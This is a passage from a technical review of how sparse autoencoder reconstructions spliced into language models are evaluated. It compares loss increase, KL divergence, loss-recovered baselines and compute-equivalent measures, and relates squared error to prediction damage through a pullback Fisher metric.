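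Context length varies between studies. Gao and colleagues use passages of 64 tokens, Delisle and Tan at most 128, and Zeng and colleagues 512, while *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which adds a penalty to discourage redundant latents, trains with 1,024. In longer passages, more reconstructions precede each prediction, and there are late positions that are absent from the training data of an autoencoder trained on short passages.

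The loss increase also depends on the evaluation text. Delisle and Tan use Wikipedia articles outside the training sample, while Zeng and colleagues use web text. An increase of 0.1 nats in one study is therefore hard to compare with the same increase in another unless the site, spliced positions, context length and text all match.

### How the loss increase differs from KL divergence

Suppose the original model has a three-token vocabulary and predicts $p = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. With the reconstruction spliced in, it predicts $q = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4)$.

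| Token | Original $p$ | Spliced $q$ | Loss increase if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.39 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

If the first token comes next, the loss does not increase, even though the splice has swapped the probabilities of the second and third tokens. The KL divergence is $0.4 \times 1.39 - 0.1 \times 1.39 \approx 0.42$ nats, whichever token comes next.

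Both measures average the log-ratio $\ln(p_i/q_i)$ over tokens, but with different weights. KL divergence weights each token by the probability the original model gave it. The loss increase weights it by how often it really occurs. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token in a given context. The expected loss increase is then

$$\sum_i r_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{q_i} - \sum_i r_i \ln\frac{r_i}{p_i} = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

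The loss increase thus measures how much further the spliced model is from the data than the original model was. If $r = p$, the second term vanishes and the expected loss increase equals $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. In general the two differ by

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \sum_i (p_i - r_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The loss increase differs from the KL divergence between the two models, although some researchers have argued that they are the same. They reason that the training target puts all its probability on the token that came next, and that cross-entropy with such a target is itself a KL divergence. That premise is correct, but this divergence runs from the target to a model, not from one model to the other. In the example, with the first token as the target $r$, $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)$ are both $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The loss increase is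 their difference, which is zero, while the KL divergence between the two models is 0.42 nats.

More text does not necessarily close the gap. If the first token always follows in this kind of context, the average loss increase stays at zero however many examples the researcher collects. The measures agree on average if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A researcher can ensure this by evaluating on text sampled from the model at its ordinary probabilities, which makes $r = p$.

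The loss increase is noisier than the KL divergence, even where the two agree on average. If the next token in the example is drawn from $p$, both average 0.42 nats. The KL divergence is 0.42 at every position, but the loss increase is 0, +1.39 or −1.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.89. Reducing the standard error of its mean to 0.01 would take roughly 7,900 independent positions.

### Why the loss can fall

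Unlike KL divergence, the loss increase can be negative. A negative value at a single position is unremarkable, and the third row of the table gives an example. The average over a large amount of text is negative only if the spliced model predicts that text better than the original model does.

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, but the top token is correct 70 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent each. The model is underconfident, so a splice that raises the top token to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.15 reduces the expected loss by 0.082 nats. The KL divergence from the original predictions is still 0.087 nats, because the predictions have changed. If the original probabilities had been accurate, the same splice would have raised the expected loss by 0.087 nats.

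### ScopeSAE and the reconstructions that beat the original

Zeng and colleagues report a negative loss increase averaged over a large evaluation set, an effect they call "reconstruction-better-than-original". Their autoencoder, ScopeSAE, works at a different layer for each token. At every position they compute a score for layers 3 to 11,

$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} \ln p(y) \cdot h_\ell,$$

where $y$ is the token that comes next. The score is a first-order estimate of how far the log-probability of $y$ would fall if the activation $h_\ell$ were set to zero. (They also standardise the scores across layers, which cannot change which one is highest.) They reconstruct the activation from the highest-scoring layer and write it back there.

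The table compares three methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with 64 active latents. RouteSAE trains a router to choose the layer, and the router chose layer 3 for 99.4 per cent of tokens.

| Method | Normalised squared error | KL divergence (their scale) | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, layer 11 | 0.13 | 109 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | +0.11 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | −0.20 |

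A different autoencoder scores best on each measure. The reported KL values are far too large to be per-token averages. They are probably sums over 512-token passages, because the code that Zeng and colleagues describe for KL training divides by the number of passages in a batch. If so, they average about 0.97 nats per token for ScopeSAE and 0.21 for TopK.

The true next token helps determine which layer is edited, during evaluation as well as training, although the reconstructed activation depends only on earlier text. The choice among nine layers could in principle leak up to $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats of information about the next token, eleven times the reported gain.

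Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with the model's own top guess in place of the true token. The loss still fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 with the true token, averaged over three training runs. When they applied the original selection rule to autoencoders trained separately on each layer, the loss rose by 0.081. Access to the true token is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss to fall.

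A better explanation is that the splice makes the model more confident. On tokens where the original model's top guess was right, ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.438 nats. Where the guess was wrong, it raised the loss by 0.144 nats. These figures imply that the guess was right about 59 per cent of the time, often enough for the average loss to fall. The underconfident model in the example above behaves the same way. A simple control would be to sharpen the original model's output by multiplying all its logits by one constant, and see how much of the 0.20 nats that recovers.

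Zeng and colleagues suggest more specifically that the autoencoder discards parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. They split the reconstruction error into a component along the gradient of the true token's log-probability and a component perpendicular to it. Adding the first back to the reconstruction lowered the loss by a further 0.111 nats, while adding the second back raised it by 0.330. So the gain comes from losing the perpendicular component. But that component is irrelevant to the prediction only when it is very small. To first order, a perpendicular change has no effect on the true token's log-probability, so a difference of 0.330 nats means the changes were too large for that approximation, or that they affected predictions at later positions.

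In another experiment, they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder with an added penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The KL figure fell from 495 to 98, and the change in loss went from −0.20 to +0.07. They take this as evidence that the gain depends on the directions the decoder had learned. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a penalty that pulls the predictions towards the original model's will tend to pull the loss towards the original's too, whatever caused the gain.

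If the goal is a model that predicts text well, ScopeSAE's reconstructions are an improvement. But researchers who use autoencoders to explain a model want an account of what that model computes, including its uncertainty and its mistakes. For them the target is a KL divergence of zero, and a loss change of −0.20 is a deviation just as +0.20 is. Measured by KL divergence, ScopeSAE changes the predictions about four and a half times as much as the TopK autoencoder does. Zeng and colleagues reply that the higher KL reflects a shift towards the correct token. That shift cannot fully explain the higher KL, because the loss rose on the 41 per cent of tokens where the original model had guessed wrong.

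The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. The loss fell on all three other models tested, by 0.12 nats on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.29 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. A fall of 1.15 nats means that replacing one activation per token with an imperfect copy more than tripled the geometric mean probability of the correct token. All four models had further training on following requests (instruction tuning), so their probabilities may fit ordinary web text poorly.

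The figures for the main model suggest the same. They imply an original loss of about 3.98 nats, which is oddly high for a model whose top guess is right 59 per cent of the time. If the loss on correct guesses averaged 0.5 nats, it would have to average about 8.9 on the rest, equivalent to giving the true token a probability of roughly 1 in 7,000. Text sampled from the original model would provide a stricter test. On that text, choosing the layer from the model's own guess could only raise the average loss. If the layer were chosen from the true token, any fall in loss would have to come from access to the answer.

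Zeng and colleagues believe that nobody had reported such an effect for sparse autoencoders before. *C$^{2}$R*, published a few months earlier, defines a loss recovered of 1 or more as a loss equal to or lower than the original model's, and describes most of the autoencoders it tests on Gemma-2-2B as reaching full recovery. This is not a clear precedent, because an autoencoder that only matches the original model's loss would also meet that definition. *C$^{2}$R* also reports KL divergence separately.

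### What splicing adds to squared error, and what it costs

Splicing accounts for an error's effect on the later layers as well as its length, but it takes more computation. To compare twenty autoencoders by squared error, a researcher can run the model once up to the site, save the activations and score all twenty on them. Splicing requires twenty further runs of the layers after the site. KL divergence also needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number, storing these for a million positions would take 200 gigabytes, so it is easier to run both versions of the model on one batch at a time and keep only the averages.

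Both measures depend on the text, since they only test reconstructions of activations that occur in it. Splicing also depends on what the model has to predict in that text. Suppose an activation near the start of a story encodes the name of a character who returns 500 tokens later. If the passage ends after 128 tokens, the model never has to predict the name from that activation. An autoencoder that fails to reconstruct the name will have a higher squared error but may not increase the loss.

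## What should the loss increase be compared with?

A loss increase of 0.2 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 18 per cent. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot without a reference point, which is usually the loss increase from deleting the activation.

### Loss recovered

This comparison takes a third run of the model, in which the researcher replaces the activation by the zero vector (*zero ablation*). *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which proposes an autoencoder made of several specialised parts, combines the three losses into *loss recovered*:

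$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss increase. The score is 1 if the spliced model's loss equals the original's, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than nothing. It can also be negative. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a standard autoencoder scored below zero at the last layer of Pythia-70M, so deleting the activation there would have done less harm than reconstructing it.

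Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats, rising to 3 when the reconstruction is spliced in and to 13 when the activation is zeroed. Loss recovered is $10/11$, or 91 per cent, even though the reconstruction lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 13.5 to 5.0 per cent. The score is high because zeroing the activation raises the loss by 11 nats, so an increase of 1 nat lowers the score by only nine percentage points.

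Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much because everything the earlier layers have computed passes through it, including the identity of the current token. If the researcher zeroes every position, the later layers receive the same input everywhere, and the model outputs one fixed distribution regardless of the text. That distribution can be worse than a uniform guess. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats, which on this scale would count as recovering 20 per cent of the loss. If a table of token frequencies had a loss of 7.5 nats, it would count as recovering half.

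Deleting the output of a single attention or feed-forward block is a much less severe baseline, because the rest of the residual stream still gets through. If deleting a block's output raises the loss by 0.2 nats and replacing it with its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.05 nats, loss recovered is 75 per cent. That is well below the 91 per cent in the first example, although the loss increase from reconstruction is a twentieth as large.

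Autoencoders on the residual stream often recover most of the loss even when their reconstruction errors are large. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, a standard autoencoder at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B recovered 98.3 per cent of the loss, although its error vectors were on average about half as long as the activations. A compressed version, with 293 times fewer learned decoder values, recovered 82.8 per cent. The unrecovered share was therefore 17.2 per cent instead of 1.7, and since both autoencoders have the same baseline, the compressed one raised the loss about ten times as much, though the paper describes it as retaining 84 per cent of the standard autoencoder's score.

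### GPT-4 at a tenth of the compute

Gao and colleagues report the clearest example of a high score despite a large drop in performance. Loss recovered was 98.2 per cent when they spliced their autoencoder of 16 million latents into GPT-4. They argue that zero ablation is too easy a baseline, and instead ask how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced model. They found that it would need 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

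Both figures can describe the same loss because language models improve slowly with compute. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. *The Journey Matters* (2025), a study of removing weights during pretraining, assumes that the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. A more general form adds a floor $E$ that no amount of compute can remove:

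$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The part above the floor, $L - E$, is the *reducible loss*. Let $C_0$ be the compute that went into the original model, and $C'$ the compute that would give the spliced model's loss. Then $E + A\,C'^{-\alpha} = L_{\text{original}} + \Delta$. Subtracting $E$ and dividing by the same equation for the original model removes $A$:

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C_0}\right)^{-\alpha} = 1 + \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{original}} - E}, \qquad \frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{original}} - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

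If zeroing GPT-4's activations raised the loss by 10 nats, the missing 1.8 per cent would be 0.18 nats, which is 12 per cent of a reducible loss of 1.5 nats. With an illustrative exponent of $\alpha = 0.05$, a 12 per cent rise in reducible loss gives $1.12^{-20} \approx 0.10$, so the spliced model is equivalent to one trained with a tenth of the compute. These are not GPT-4's actual losses, but they show that an autoencoder can recover 98.2 per cent of the loss while the spliced model matches one trained with only 10 per cent of the compute.

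No later compute-equivalent figure for a sparse autoencoder seems to have appeared. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports one for a related method, which splits a model's weights into components rather than its activations into latents. The paper takes the figure from the original model's training curve, so it needs no scaling law. A result of 50 per cent means that the rebuilt model predicts as well as the original did halfway through pretraining. With all the learned components switched on, the rebuilt model recovered about 82 per cent of the compute. This figure can't fairly be compared with Gao and colleagues' 10 per cent, because their autoencoder could use only a small number of active latents. A training curve also tends to give a higher figure than a scaling law. Halfway through a run the learning rate is usually still high, so the model is worse than one whose training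 schedule was designed for half the compute.

### A rough estimate from the Pythia models

The losses that Delisle and Tan publish allow a rough estimate for smaller models. Four of their models belong to the Pythia family, which share a tokeniser and were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. For each spliced model, the table gives the size of an intact Pythia model with the same loss, estimated by interpolating between the intact models on a logarithmic scale of size.

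| Model | Original loss | Loss increase | Spliced loss | Size of an intact model with that loss | Share of original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.16 | 4.11 | about 130M | 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.11 | 3.30 | about 1.0B | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.24 | 3.20 | about 1.3B | 19% |

With one sparse autoencoder reconstruction spliced in, Pythia-6.9B predicts slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B, which is about a fifth its size. Pythia-160M, given the same treatment, predicts like an intact model four fifths its size. The loss increase in nats is one and a half times as large for Pythia-6.9B as for Pythia-160M. Because the loss curve flattens as models grow, the same increase in nats makes a larger model match an intact model that is a smaller fraction of its size.

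The estimate is crude because it depends on single training runs and a few widely spaced model sizes, and because five million training tokens may have been too few for the largest model's autoencoder. Better autoencoders would probably increase the loss less.

### Limits of the compute comparison

A researcher who has only the final version of a model can't calculate its compute equivalent without a scaling law from somewhere else, and the result is sensitive to that law. If $\alpha$ is 0.10 instead of 0.05, a 12 per cent rise in reducible loss corresponds to 32 per cent of the compute instead of 10. The floor $E$ is also uncertain, since nobody can observe it directly. For small increases, however, only the local slope of the curve matters:

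$$\ln\frac{C'}{C_0} \approx -\frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,(L_{\text{original}} - E)}.$$

The denominator is the rate at which loss falls as the logarithm of compute rises. Two fits with different floors give the same compute share if they have the same slope. A fit to models close to the original in size is therefore enough when the damage is small, but large damage requires extrapolation.

Two models with equal loss can also behave differently. A small model has learned less overall, while a damaged large model may keep most of its knowledge but lose one specific kind of information. Benchmark accuracy after splicing can reveal such differences, which are hidden when loss is averaged over all tokens.

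The compute share can also make modest damage sound catastrophic. Losing "90 per cent of the compute" may mean a 12 per cent rise in reducible loss, and a researcher who studies how a model picks a plural verb may not need the spliced model to be good at everything. But narrow tests are easier to pass, because a few directions could reproduce the model's behaviour on a handful of similar sentences without being the ones it relies on elsewhere. Loss on varied text is a harder test, so a large drop in equivalent compute is a real objection to a claim to have found the model's general components.

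### Other baselines and other denominators

*Mean ablation* replaces the activation with the average activation instead of zero. An autoencoder that has learned only the mean gets no credit under this baseline or normalised squared error, but it can get credit under zero ablation.

The mean still contains no information about the text, so under mean ablation at every position the model also outputs one fixed distribution. Mean ablation is a stricter baseline than zero ablation only if that distribution predicts better, which is likely but not guaranteed. Massive activations can make mean ablation very damaging too. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the first principal component alone with its mean more than tripled the loss, so a mean-ablation score for that model would depend mostly on how well that single direction is reconstructed.

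Ognev and colleagues use mean ablation as the baseline for their shared dictionary. On average over four models, separate autoencoders recovered 96.3 per cent of the loss and the shared dictionary recovered 95.7 per cent. For the Qwen model, the scores were 97.4 and 95.8 per cent, so the shared dictionary left about 60 per cent more of the loss unrecovered. The KL divergence from the original model was higher by a similar proportion, at 0.309 nats compared with 0.186.

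Ognev and colleagues cite *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, for their "CE-recovered" metric, but they use a different baseline. *SAEBench* defines the metric with zero ablation, as do *Beyond Redundancy* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, so zero ablation remained in use well after Gao and colleagues criticised it in 2024.

*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies the zero-ablation score to ESM2-15B, a language model for protein sequences. Proteins use 20 standard amino acids, so uniform guessing gives a loss of only about 3.0 nats, compared with 10.8 for a text model with 50,000 tokens. If zeroing reduced both models to uniform guessing, and the original loss was 2.0 nats for the protein model and 2.8 for the text model, a loss increase of 0.1 nats would give the protein model a score of 90 per cent and the text model about 99 per cent.

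A third version needs no ablation at all. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, from February 2026, divides the loss increase by the original loss and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\text{CE}_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_{\text{original}}} = 2 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 0 here means that the loss has doubled. The post warns readers not to compare these scores with ablation-based ones. In one of its results, an autoencoder with eight active latents in the middle of Pythia-410M scored 0.235, which means that the loss rose by 76.5 per cent. If the original loss was 3 nats and zero-ablation raised it to 12, the same autoencoder would have a zero-ablation score of about 0.75.

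There is some justification for dividing by the original loss. If the floor $E$ is zero, as in the scaling law of *The Journey Matters*, the compute formula depends only on the ratio $L_{\text{spliced}}/L_{\text{original}}$ and $\alpha$. In Delisle and Tan's results, splicing raises the loss by 0.080 nats in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, which is 2.0 per cent of GPT-2's original loss and 2.8 per cent of Gemma's. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and no floor, those increases correspond to about 67 and 58 per cent of the original compute. This is only an illustration, because the true exponents may differ between the two model families.

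Reporting the raw increase in nats avoids the choice of baseline, but the increase is an average per token, and token length varies between tokenisers. An increase of 0.1 nats per token adds up to a larger increase per page of text if the tokens are shorter. Another possible baseline is the loss increase from a random perturbation with the same norm as the reconstruction error, which tests whether the direction of the error matters.

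### One set of losses under each definition

The table scores two imaginary autoencoders, A and B, at the same site in the same model. The original loss is 2 nats. Zero ablation raises it to 13, and mean ablation raises it to 8. The compute row assumes $\alpha = 0.05$ and no floor.

| Measure | A: spliced loss 3.0 | B: spliced loss 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | 1.0 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 90.9% | 98.2% |
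| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Score relative to original loss | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Equivalent compute | 0.03% | 15% |

Every measure ranks B above A. The measures always rank two autoencoders in the same order if they are at the same site and tested on the same model and text, because each measure then depends only on the spliced loss. The choice of measure does affect how large the difference looks. A and B differ by seven percentage points on the zero-ablation measure and by a factor of about 500 on the compute measure.

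Rankings can be wrong when the scores come from different papers. One paper might report A's zero-ablation score as 0.91 while another reports B's score relative to the original loss as 0.90, with both calling it "CE recovered". A would then look slightly better even though it raises the loss five times as much. Readers can convert between the definitions only if the papers also report the original, spliced and ablated losses.

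## When does squared error predict the loss increase?

Among autoencoders of one design, squared error predicts the damage to the model well. Gao and colleagues spliced reconstructions from autoencoders of different sizes, all with an L0 of 128, into GPT-2 small. Both the KL divergence and the loss increase followed a clean power law in the MSE, $c \cdot \text{MSE}^{\,b}$. Halving the MSE would halve the damage if $b$ were 1 and reduce it by about 65 per cent if $b$ were 1.5, but they give no exponents in their text.

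*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides similar evidence by splitting the reconstruction error of autoencoders at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered roughly as much of the loss as expected from its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

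The relation fails in three other comparisons that Gao and colleagues made:

- At equal MSE, TopK autoencoders raised the loss less than autoencoders with other activation functions. The result was the same on GPT-4, though they are less confident in those runs.
- When they increased the number of active latents in a TopK autoencoder after training, MSE improved slightly at first and then became much worse. The loss changed less.
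- Across the layers of GPT-2 small, normalised MSE had no clear relation to the loss increase. It fell in the last two layers, where splicing did the most damage.

### From an error to a change in the predictions

All three exceptions are possible because a language model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. For small errors, a short derivation shows exactly how the loss increase depends on the error.

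Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Splicing in $\hat{x}$ changes the activation by $-e$, so to first order it changes the logits by $\Delta z \approx -Je$. Putting the new logits through the softmax gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \ln \sum_i p_i \exp(\Delta z_i) - \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z).$$

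The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, where each token counts in proportion to its original probability. Raising all logits by the same amount therefore has no effect, and changing the logit of a very improbable token has almost none. In matrix form, the variance is $\Delta z^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\Delta z$, and substituting $-Je$ for $\Delta z$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

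*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls $F$ the pullback Fisher metric and uses it to find ways of steering a model with few side effects. $F$ contains only first derivatives of the later layers, although those layers are nonlinear. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) explains why this leaves nothing out at second order. The layers' second derivatives are multiplied by the first derivative of the KL divergence, which is zero when there is no error.

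The formula is accurate for small disturbances in real models. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared predicted and measured KL divergence for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted values had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

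The expected loss increase differs from the KL divergence when the model's probabilities $p$ don't match the real frequencies $r$. For a small error, the difference is about $(r-p)^\top Je$, which grows in proportion to the length of the error rather than its square. This difference can average out over many tokens if errors raise the loss as often as they lower it. Otherwise, a small error can change the loss by much more than the quadratic formula predicts.

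### Equal squared error, unequal damage

Squared error is $e^\top e$, which weighs every direction equally. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and $F = \mathrm{diag}(10,\ 0.01)$, so the model is a thousand times more sensitive along the first axis. An error of length 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 along either axis, but the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.05$ nats along the first and $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$ nats along the second.

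Autoencoders make errors in many directions, so what matters is how the squared error divides between them. The table shows four imaginary autoencoders.

| Autoencoder | MSE, first axis | MSE, second axis | Total MSE | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.0250 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.0050 | 0.0150 | 0.020 | 0.0251 |
| D | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.0450 |

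B has half of A's error in each direction and half its KL divergence. C has twice A's MSE, but the extra error lies along the insensitive axis, so its KL divergence is almost the same as A's. D has the same MSE as A but 1.8 times the KL divergence.

In general, the average KL divergence for small errors is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s \cdot \text{MSE}, \qquad s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^\top F e]}{\mathbb{E}[e^\top e]},$$

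where $s$ is the model's average sensitivity to the errors this autoencoder makes. If autoencoders differ only in size, their errors may shrink without changing much in direction. Then $s$ stays constant and KL divergence is proportional to MSE. If $s$ drifts steadily as the autoencoders grow, the result can still be a power law, with an exponent other than 1.

The exceptions correspond to changes in $s$. At equal MSE, TopK errors must fall more often in directions, or on tokens, where the model is less sensitive. Moving the splice to a later layer changes $F$, because fewer layers remain before the output. Changing the training objective can also have a large effect. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an autoencoder trained on KL divergence matched the loss increase of a standard one, even though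 its reconstruction errors were much larger.

Activating extra latents after training resembles the move from A to C. The extra latents add error, but the model is not very sensitive to it. Gao and colleagues describe the rise in MSE as a kind of overfitting to the training value of $k$. The effect on the loss may be smaller because much of the added error only makes the reconstruction too long. A latent's value is positive when the activation points partly along its encoder direction, and the decoder direction starts out parallel to the encoder direction, so each extra latent probably adds a vector that points partly along the activation. Later layers correct some errors of length (see the discussion of shrinkage below). Rescaling the reconstructions would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

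### How uneven is the sensitivity of real models?

The imaginary model's sensitivity varies by a factor of 1,000. In GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues could compute $F$ exactly, the ratio between the most and least sensitive directions was typically between 50 and 95 million, depending on the layer. They also calculated an effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the sensitivity. The median effective rank was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, out of 768 dimensions. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they had to restrict the calculation to the 50 most sensitive directions, and found effective ranks between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 dimensions.

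These figures each describe a single context. $F$ depends on the activation and the predicted probabilities, so a direction that hardly matters for one token may matter for the next. A researcher therefore can't find 18 important directions and discard the other 750 for every context.

An error in a random direction spreads over all 768 dimensions, most of which have little effect. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed the residual stream before layer 6 on about two million tokens. Perturbations along the difference between two real activations changed the predictions more than perturbations of the same length in uniformly random directions. Differences between two artificial vectors with the same covariance as real activations had nearly the same effect. *Features that Make a Difference*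 (2024) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2's later layers, where the loss changes faster towards another activation than in a random direction.

This partly justifies squared error as a training objective. An autoencoder reduces its MSE most by reconstructing the directions in which activations vary a lot, and the model tends to be more sensitive to those directions than to random ones. This is not always true, and with massive activations, variance can be a very poor measure of the information a researcher wants.

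Picozzi removed single active latents from a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-410M to test how much an error's direction helps predict its effect, beyond its length. If the decoder directions have length one, a latent's activation value is the length of the error caused by removing it. Over 303 removals, the activation value was a good guide to the resulting KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.896. The quadratic formula, which also accounts for direction, ranked the removals almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

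Distances between activations are also partly arbitrary. Picozzi notes that any invertible linear change of the activation's coordinates leaves the predictions the same if the later layers reverse it. Suppose a copy of a model multiplies the activation's second coordinate by ten, and its later layers divide that coordinate by ten before using it. An error of 0.1 in that coordinate becomes 1, so its squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, while the KL divergence stays the same. Normalising the MSE doesn't solve this, because it divides the error in all directions by the same number.

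### Large errors

A normalised MSE of 0.2 means the error is about 45 per cent as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean. An error of that size may be too large for a formula derived for small errors.

The softmax alone can make the formula fail. Suppose the model gives its top token a probability of 0.99, and an error lowers only that token's logit.

| Fall in the top logit | KL from the quadratic formula | Exact KL |
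|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 0.178 | 1.554 |
| 9 | 0.401 | 4.317 |

The quadratic formula uses the sensitivity at the original prediction. For the top logit this is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 at the start, but it reaches 0.25 when the token's probability has fallen to one half. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the exact expression, which averages the sensitivity along the whole path from the old logits to the new ones:

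$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\Delta z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_t) - p_t p_t^\top\big)\Delta z\,dt,$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution after a fraction $t$ of the change. The approximation can also be too high. Raising the top logit by 6 gives a true KL divergence of 0.05 nats instead of the predicted 0.178, because the model becomes even more certain and less sensitive.

In the table, KL divergence stays low at first and then rises almost in a straight line. Lee and Heimersheim found curves of this shape, with a plateau followed by a more linear rise, when they increased the size of disturbances in GPT-2. The middle layers could produce such a plateau by correcting small errors, but a plateau can also occur without such correction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a step-like curve even for disturbances just before the logits, where no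 layers remain to correct them.

When errors are large, KL divergence can thus stop being proportional to MSE even if the errors' directions stay the same. An autoencoder whose errors mostly remain on the plateau, where the model's output barely changes, may increase the loss much less than one whose errors are slightly larger. An average MSE also doesn't show how the errors are distributed over tokens, since many moderate errors on the plateau can have the same MSE as a few errors large enough to change the prediction.

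The formula may still rank directions well after its values become inaccurate. In Picozzi's experiments on changing a model's behaviour, it predicted how much smaller one direction's side effects would be than another's. The measured advantage was 92 per cent of the predicted one for the smallest changes and 76 per cent for the largest, so the prediction became less accurate but remained useful. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the quadratic formula is guaranteed to be accurate. In a small artificial model, their steering direction stayed very close to the best one even for steps typically 82 to 1,183 times that radius.

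### Effects on later tokens

So far, $F$ has described only one prediction, but errors also carry over to later ones. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) writes the same quadratic formula for the logits at any chosen position. With reconstructions spliced in everywhere, the effects of the errors at that position and all earlier ones add up:

$$\Delta z_t \approx -\sum_{s \le t} J_{ts}\,e_s,$$

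where $e_s$ is the error at position $s$ and $J_{ts}$ describes its effect on the logits at position $t$. The KL divergence depends on the square of this sum, so it matters whether the errors reinforce each other.

Suppose 100 earlier errors each change the logit of one token by 0.01. If they all lower it, the total change is 1, and so is its square. If their signs are random and independent, the square of the total change averages only $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$. The quadratic formula therefore gives 100 times as much KL divergence in the first case, although the MSE is the same. An autoencoder that makes the same mistake throughout a passage can be worse than its MSE suggests.

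The first position of a text illustrates how a direction's importance depends on which prediction one measures. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector at this position has a norm more than ten times as large as at other positions. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoders reconstructed this vector with a lower normalised MSE than the others, but that splicing in the reconstruction harmed the prediction more at this position. They suggest that the vector's large component is mainly used by attention at later positions. If so, reconstructing that component accurately lowers the normalised error but does not help the prediction at the first position, which depends on a much smaller part of the vector.

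### Reconstructions that are too short

Shrinkage makes reconstructions systematically too short, but much of this error can be harmless. If a reconstruction has the right direction but only 80 per cent of the right length, its squared error is $(1-0.8)^2 = 4$ per cent of the activation's squared length. But transformers normally apply *layer normalisation* before each attention or feed-forward block. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by 0.8 does not change the result.

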